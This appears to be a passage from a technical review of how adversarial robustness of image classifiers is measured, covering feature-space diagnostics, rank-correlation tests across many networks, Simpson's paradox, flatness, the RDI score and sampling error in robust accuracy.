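| Attack used in training | Accuracy under own attack | Accuracy under FGSM | Displacement under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 53.3% | 53.3% | 0.21 |
| ℓ2 | 49.9% | 48.5% | About 0.25 |
| ℓ∞ | 74.1% | 19.2% | 0.30 |
| None | Not applicable | 3.8% | 0.41 |

The ℓ∞-trained network has the best accuracy under its own attack but the largest displacement of the three defended networks. When all the networks are attacked with FGSM, they rank in the same order on both measures, so the disagreement mostly reflects the unequal attacks. Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge that attacks with the same nominal radius were not equally difficult, and they take this as a reason to report displacement alongside accuracy. Testing every network with the same, stronger attack would solve the problem more directly.

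Their main measurements also come from a three-dimensional embedding made with M-PHATE, a method designed to preserve which points are close together. For the ordinary networks under FGSM at 16/255, neighbour recovery was 87.4% in the original 64 dimensions but only 24.7% in three. Someone looking at the picture would think the attack had scattered the points, when most had stayed near their clean versions. Paiton and colleagues warn that projections can distort distances and place different points on top of one another, so they cut slices instead.

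M-PHATE also links each clean point to its attacked version, with a strength that depends on the distance between them relative to the average for that network. If all these distances doubled, the links would be just as strong, so positions in the embedding do not independently measure how far the attack moved the points.

Even in the original 64 dimensions, an attack can cause many errors while moving the points only slightly. The same FGSM attack at 16/255 reduced the ordinary networks' accuracy from 89.3% to 29.6%, although 87.4% of the attacked points still had their clean versions nearby. At 4/255, accuracy had already fallen to 80.6%, even though 100% of the attacked points had their clean versions nearby and the discrepancy test found no significant difference between the clean and attacked points.

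This can happen because a movement's effect on the label depends on its direction. Suppose a network has two features and its logit margin equals the first one. Moving an image from (0.1, 3) to (0.1, 8) leaves the margin unchanged, while moving it to (−0.1, 3) changes the label, though the movement is only 1/25 as long. The discrepancy between whole clouds can miss even large movements, because it ignores which points belong together. If an attack gave every cat the features of a dog and every dog those of a cat, the clean and attacked clouds could be identical while every prediction was wrong.

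## Comparing models and testing the diagnostics

Ismalej and colleagues tested their feature-space measures on 48 small networks, and some other diagnostics have been tested on as few as four. A researcher needs only one network to explain why it fails on a particular image, but using a diagnostic to rank networks by robustness requires evidence from many networks whose robustness has been measured in another way.

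### How to test a diagnostic

1. Collect networks that differ in design and training.
2. Compute the diagnostic for each one, using the same images and settings.
3. Measure the target, such as robust accuracy under a strong attack, for the same networks.
4. Compute a rank correlation between the two, such as Kendall's τ.
5. Repeat the calculation within groups of similar networks.

With only a few networks, τ can be high by chance. Zhang, Li and colleagues used four networks to test their Fisher measure on CIFAR-10. Four networks have only 24 possible orders, so a random score ranks them perfectly about 4% of the time. With ten networks and an unrelated score, τ has a standard deviation of about 0.25, so values near 0.4 are unsurprising.

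The robustness score chosen as the target also affects the result. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) scored a large collection of classifiers under two attack protocols, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.64. Nearly all of the classifiers did very poorly under AutoAttack, and the average score fell from 0.20 to 0.04. A weaker attack produces a wider range of scores for such networks, but their ranking may then mostly reflect how easily that attack finds adversarial examples.

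Results also depend on the radius. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) correlated robust accuracy with scores for how closely networks match human behaviour and brain recordings, and some correlations changed considerably as the radius grew. Using the area under the accuracy curve avoids having to choose one radius, but *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) points out that this area depends on clean accuracy, so it can't fairly compare networks whose clean accuracy differs.

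### A study of 1,344 networks

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, ran a much larger test. (The team overlaps with the one that designed bridged adversarial training.) They trained 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks by combining eight training choices:

| Choice | Settings |
|---|---|
| Architecture | ResNet-18 and two wide residual networks |
| Training method | Ordinary, adversarial training, TRADES, MART |
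| Steps in the training attack | 1 or 10 |
| Optimiser | Standard, or with adversarial weight perturbation |
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128 or 256 |
| Random crops and flips | No or yes |
| Extra training images | No or yes |
| Early stopping | No or yes |

Adversarial weight perturbation trains a network to withstand small harmful changes to both its weights and its input. The full grid has 1,536 combinations, but ordinary training has no attack steps to vary, which leaves 1,344.

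The team attacked every network with ten-step PGD at 8/255 and computed the diagnostics on the training images. Their target was the robust generalisation gap:

$$\text{gap}=\text{robust accuracy on training images}-\text{robust accuracy on test images}.$$

A large gap is a sign of robust overfitting, in which a network learns to resist attacks on its training images but not on new ones. The gaps ranged from 0 to 70 percentage points. Some networks had 100% robust accuracy on training images, but none exceeded about 65% on test images. The gap remains a common measure, and *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports it with the same ten-step attack.

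The table below gives τ between each of four diagnostics and the gap. Each entry in the last three columns is the average τ, with its standard deviation, over all groups whose networks differ in only one training choice.

| Diagnostic | All networks | Only the training method varies | Only the attack steps vary | Only early stopping varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability margin, attacked images | 0.79 | 0.80 ± 0.14 | 0.84 ± 0.55 | 0.59 ± 0.71 |
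| KL divergence | −0.45 | −0.36 ± 0.36 | −0.71 ± 0.71 | −0.45 ± 0.74 |
| Input-gradient norm | −0.42 | −0.29 ± 0.36 | −0.62 ± 0.78 | −0.50 ± 0.69 |
| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.45 | 0.07 ± 1.00 | −0.11 ± 0.66 |

Kim, Park and colleagues conclude from the wide spread that no diagnostic estimates the gap reliably in every setting. But part of the spread arises because the number of attack steps has only two settings, so each group contains two networks and its τ can only be 1 or −1. An average τ of −0.71 therefore implies a standard deviation of about 0.70. That average also means that the network with the lower divergence had the larger gap in about 86% of pairs. For boundary thickness, the split is close to even.

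### A small gap is different from high robustness

Three invented networks show how far apart the gap and robustness can be:

| Network | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Adversarially trained, stopped early | 60% | 52% | 8 points |
| Adversarially trained to the end | 95% | 48% | 47 points |

The undefended network has the smallest gap because it is not robust to begin with. The third network has by far the largest gap, but it is only slightly less robust on test images than the second.

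The definition of the gap also helps explain the high correlation for the attacked margin. An attacked training image counts towards robust accuracy when its margin is positive, so the average margin on those images tends to rise with robust training accuracy, the first term of the gap. To remove this effect, the team grouped networks with nearly the same average loss on attacked training images and computed τ within each group. They also repeated the original analysis with robust accuracy on test images as the target.

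| Diagnostic, computed on training images | τ with the gap | τ with the gap, similar training loss | τ with robust accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability margin, attacked images | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Probability margin, clean images | 0.24 | −0.02 | −0.14 |
| KL divergence | −0.45 | −0.09 | −0.45 |
| Empirical Lipschitz constant | −0.23 | −0.11 | −0.40 |
| Input-gradient norm | −0.42 | −0.35 | −0.17 |
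| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | 0.06 | 0.32 |

The KL divergence has a correlation of −0.45 with both targets. Networks with a lower divergence tended to be more robust on test images, which is what a user of the network cares about, but they also tended to have larger gaps. The correlation with the gap is therefore not, on its own, a good reason to avoid smoothness. Larger attacked margins also accompanied both larger gaps and higher robust accuracy.

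Kim, Park and colleagues argue that increasing the margin beyond a certain point harms robust generalisation. Their scatter plot supports a limited version of this claim. The networks with the highest robust accuracy on test images had an average loss of about 0.5 to 1.0 on attacked training images, and pushing the loss lower did not help. A rank correlation can't describe a relation that rises and then falls, so a scatter plot should accompany it.

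Among networks with similar training loss, the norm of the loss gradient was the only diagnostic in the table that kept much of its correlation with the gap. Larger gradients went with smaller gaps, which may seem surprising. One likely reason is that networks are very confident on images they have memorised, and high confidence shrinks the loss gradient.

Among networks with an attacked training loss of at most 1.5, the team fitted this formula for the gap in percentage points:

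$$\text{gap}\approx57.32-23.87\times\text{attacked training loss}-514.11\times\text{input-gradient norm}.$$

The formula predicts a gap of 18 points for a loss of 1.0 and a gradient norm of 0.03, and a gap of 45 points for a loss of 0.3 and a norm of 0.01. The τ between predicted and measured gaps was 0.81. A formula with the same two inputs had an average τ of 0.77 when the team fitted it on some networks and tested it on others.

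Robust accuracy on test images was much harder to predict. Regressions that combined the attacked training loss with one other diagnostic explained 86% to 91% of the variation in the gap, but only 4% to 48% of the variation in robust accuracy. A researcher who already has the training results can therefore use these diagnostics to study overfitting, but they are a poor replacement for attacking the test images.

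### Simpson's paradox

A correlation can change sign when a researcher combines groups, an effect called Simpson's paradox. Suppose someone trains three networks with each of two methods, P and Q:

| Network | KL divergence | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.10 | 50% |
| P2 | 0.12 | 51% |
| P3 | 0.14 | 52% |
| Q1 | 0.30 | 44% |
| Q2 | 0.32 | 45% |
| Q3 | 0.34 | 46% |

Within each method, the network with the higher divergence is always more robust, so τ is 1. But every P network has a lower divergence and higher robust accuracy than every Q network. Divergence and robust accuracy therefore rank the 6 pairs within a method in the same order and the 9 pairs between methods in opposite orders, which gives an overall τ of −0.2 across the 15 pairs.

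Both answers are correct for different purposes. Someone choosing among networks trained with method P should use the correlation within that group, while choosing between the methods requires the comparison across groups. With only two methods, there is only one such comparison.

Kim, Park and colleagues therefore also computed τ with one training choice fixed and the others free to vary. Boundary thickness had almost no correlation with the gap across the whole collection, but it correlated strongly when they fixed the training method to adversarial training. This reconciles their result with the original boundary-thickness study, which had compared only adversarially trained networks. Restricting the collection to networks with an attacked training loss of at most 1.5 also changed the τ for boundary thickness, from −0.02 to −0.50.

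Differences in architecture can obscure a relation in the same way. One diagnostic based on the size of the weights ranged from about 50 to 100 for ResNet-18 and from 140 to 200 for one of the wider networks. Its correlation with the gap was 0.18 overall but averaged 0.37 when the architecture was fixed.

### The check on published models

The team repeated the analysis on more than 100 models from RobustBench, covering CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The models included transformers and networks trained on synthetic images, neither of which appeared in the main study. Probability margins, cross-entropy and the input-gradient norm each had an absolute correlation of at least 0.25 with the gap on all three datasets.

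It could not be as detailed as the main study because RobustBench does not record some training choices, such as early stopping. Dividing the models by architecture left small groups, and ImageNet had too few models to divide at all. Larger groups should now be possible, since by July 2026 Bunzel counted 38 robust models for CIFAR-100 and 30 for ImageNet under ℓ∞ attacks, in addition to the 98 for CIFAR-10.

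Relying on ten-step PGD is another limitation. Kim, Park and colleagues estimated that running AutoAttack on all their networks would take at least a year on six GPUs, so they instead compared the gaps under the two attacks for 30 published CIFAR-10 models. The relation was almost linear, with two exceptions, including MMA, which had also stood out for its weak margin consistency. The comparison does not cover the 1,344 networks themselves, some of which may have masked gradients that ten-step PGD would miss.

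### Flatness in the space of weights

Flatness measures how little the loss rises when the network's weights change, rather than its input. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports that adversarially trained networks with flatter loss surfaces have smaller gaps between training and test robustness. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) measured flatness numerically instead of judging it by eye. They changed each layer's weights at random by up to half of that layer's norm, attacked the images again and recorded the average rise in loss. Flatter networks were more robust on test images.

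In the 1,344-network study, the same kind of measure correlated at −0.36 with the gap and −0.42 with robust accuracy on test images. Lower values mean flatter networks, so flatter networks tended to have larger gaps but higher robust accuracy. The second result agrees with Stutz and colleagues, whose main comparison also used performance on attacked test images. Most other flatness measures had almost no correlation with the gap. Training for flatness can still help, because a correlation across finished networks doesn't show the effect of changing how a network is trained.

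Flatness also depends on the scale of the weights. Stutz and colleagues rescaled one network's weights without affecting its robustness, and the largest curvature of its loss changed from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936, depending on the direction of the rescaling. Measuring weight changes relative to each layer's size avoids this dependence. *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) combines curvature with weight norms in a single measure.

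Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found a related fault in a flatness score for the last layer. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class changes no prediction but can make the score arbitrarily large. A published robustness certificate based on this score also left out the slope of the loss at individual images. In a small counterexample, the loss rose more than 210 times as much as the certificate allowed.

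### RDI and other scores that need no attack

A score computed from clean images alone would save a great deal of computing time. Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, propose one, the Robustness Difference Index, based on how tightly a network groups its features:

1. Run the test images through the network and group them by predicted class.
2. Average the features in each group to get a centre for each class.
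3. Compute the average distance from images to their own class centre, $D_{\text{intra}}$.
4. Compute the average distance from the class centres to their overall mean, $D_{\text{inter}}$.
5. Combine the two:

$$\mathrm{RDI}=\frac{D_{\text{inter}}-D_{\text{intra}}}{\max(D_{\text{inter}},D_{\text{intra}})}.$$

If the distances are 5 between classes and 3 within them, RDI is 0.4. Higher values should indicate greater robustness. RDI took an average of 4.4 seconds per network, compared with 133 seconds for PGD.

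Song and colleagues tested six or seven ordinary networks on each of five image datasets. On every dataset, RDI ranked the networks in exactly the same order as their average accuracy under four attacks. A random score has a 1 in 720 chance of matching the order of six networks, so these matches are unlikely to be luck.

The attacks, however, were weak. On CIFAR-10, the stated ℓ∞ radius was 0.1, or about 25/255, but PGD took ten steps of 0.0025, so it could move a pixel value at most 0.025 from its starting point. The undefended networks kept 9% to 27% accuracy under this attack, whereas the accuracy of Gomes's undefended network had fallen to 0% at a radius of 8/255.

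The results also fail a standard sanity check, because the gradient-free Square Attack fooled networks more often than PGD did. This was true for all six networks on each of CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, even though Square Attack had only 200 queries on CIFAR-10. RDI therefore predicted accuracy under attacks that missed many adversarial examples, and it might not predict true robust accuracy equally well.

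Song and colleagues also computed RDI for adversarially trained networks, and nearly all scored higher than their ordinary counterparts. They did not report accuracy under attack for these networks, so the comparison doesn't show whether RDI can rank defended networks by robustness. None of their tests included a defence known to mask gradients.

In principle, RDI has one advantage on masked networks. Goodfellow's staircase leaves ordinary 8-bit images and their features unchanged, so it would not raise RDI, although it raises the CLEVER score. But RDI does not measure how the network behaves between the clean images. If a network gave all clean images in each class identical features, $D_{\text{intra}}$ would be zero and RDI would be 1, even if a tiny change to any image moved its features to another class.

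Talluri ran a stronger test of a variant of RDI that uses the distances between pairs of class centres. The variant's ranking of ten robust CIFAR-10 models correlated with their ranking under AutoAttack (τ = 0.82). On its own, it flagged only 42% of the 12 set-ups known to mask gradients. RDI may be useful for choosing which models to attack first, but models with high scores still need to be attacked.

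### Sampling error in robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is a share of images, so it varies with the choice of images. If a network classifies a share $p$ of $n$ random images correctly under attack, an approximate 95% interval is

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

| Number of images | Interval at 50% robust accuracy | Interval at 10% robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±5.9 points |
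| 300 | ±5.7 points | ±3.4 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±1.9 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | ±0.6 points |

Halving the interval takes four times as many images. The formula fails when no image survives, because it gives an interval of zero width. If 0 of 100 images survive, a true accuracy of up to about 3% is still plausible, by the same $3/n$ rule that applies to random sampling in the threat set.

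The interval describes uncertainty about new images of the same kind. If two papers report results from attacks on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, those results have no sampling error relative to that test set, but they do relative to other photographs. The interval also treats the trained network as fixed. Only some of Li and colleagues' otherwise identical TRADES runs had masked gradients, and testing a single run on more images would not have revealed this variation. A claim about a training method therefore needs evidence from several trained networks.

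### Paired comparisons

When two networks face the same images, comparing their separate intervals wastes information. Suppose an evaluator attacks both on 1,000 images and gets these results:

| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A correct** | 480 | 20 |
| **A wrong** | 45 | 455 |

Network A has 50.0% robust accuracy and network B has 52.5%. If the evaluator had used two separate random samples, the 95% interval for the 2.5-point difference would be ±4.4 points, too wide to tell which network is more robust.

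With the same images, the 935 on which the networks agree don't affect the difference. Only the other 65 matter, and B wins 45 of them. If $b$ and $c$ are the two counts of disagreement, the interval for the difference is

$$\frac{c-b}{n}\pm\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(c-b)^2}{n}}.$$

With $b=20$ and $c=45$, this gives 2.5 ± 1.6 points, so B is probably more robust to this attack. If the networks' results had differed on 425 images, with only B correct on 225 of them, each network's accuracy would be unchanged but the interval would be ±4.0 points. The evaluator needs the per-image results to tell these cases apart, which is another reason to save them.

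### Why more images do not fix a weak attack

Sampling error shrinks as the number of images grows, but the error from a weak attack stays the same. Suppose a network's true robust accuracy is 40%, and PGD overestimates it by 6 points. With 100 images, a typical 95% confidence interval is 46 ± 9.8%, which includes the true value. With 10,000 images, the interval narrows to 46 ± 1.0% and no longer includes the true value.

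*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) provides a real comparison, with accuracies for published ImageNet models on the same 1,000 images at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. These are four of the models:

| Model | Hundred-step PGD | AutoAttack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 46.0% | 43.1% | 2.9 points |
| Wide ResNet-50 (Chen, 2024) | 48.4% | 42.4% | 6.0 points |
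| XCiT-M12 | 50.1% | 47.0% | 3.1 points |
| ConvNeXt-T (Singh, 2023) | 55.1% | 50.1% | 5.0 points |

The wide ResNet's drop of 6.0 points is about twice the half-width of its sampling interval. It also reverses the model's ranking against XCiT-S12, which the wide ResNet leads by 2.4 points under PGD but trails by 0.7 under AutoAttack. This shows that the lead under PGD was unreliable, but 0.7 points is only seven images, too few to establish that XCiT-S12 is more robust.

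If an attack overestimates every network's robust accuracy by the same amount, the differences between networks are still correct. The ranking becomes less reliable when the overestimates differ, as they do when one network masks its gradients or needs many more attack steps. Huang and colleagues found large differences of this kind among 42 encoders, and drift predicted which encoders would lose the most accuracy under a longer attack. Some of those losses were more than ten times the sampling error, which was about 3 points with 994 images. An evaluator with spare computing time would therefore have learned far more by running more attack steps than by testing more images.
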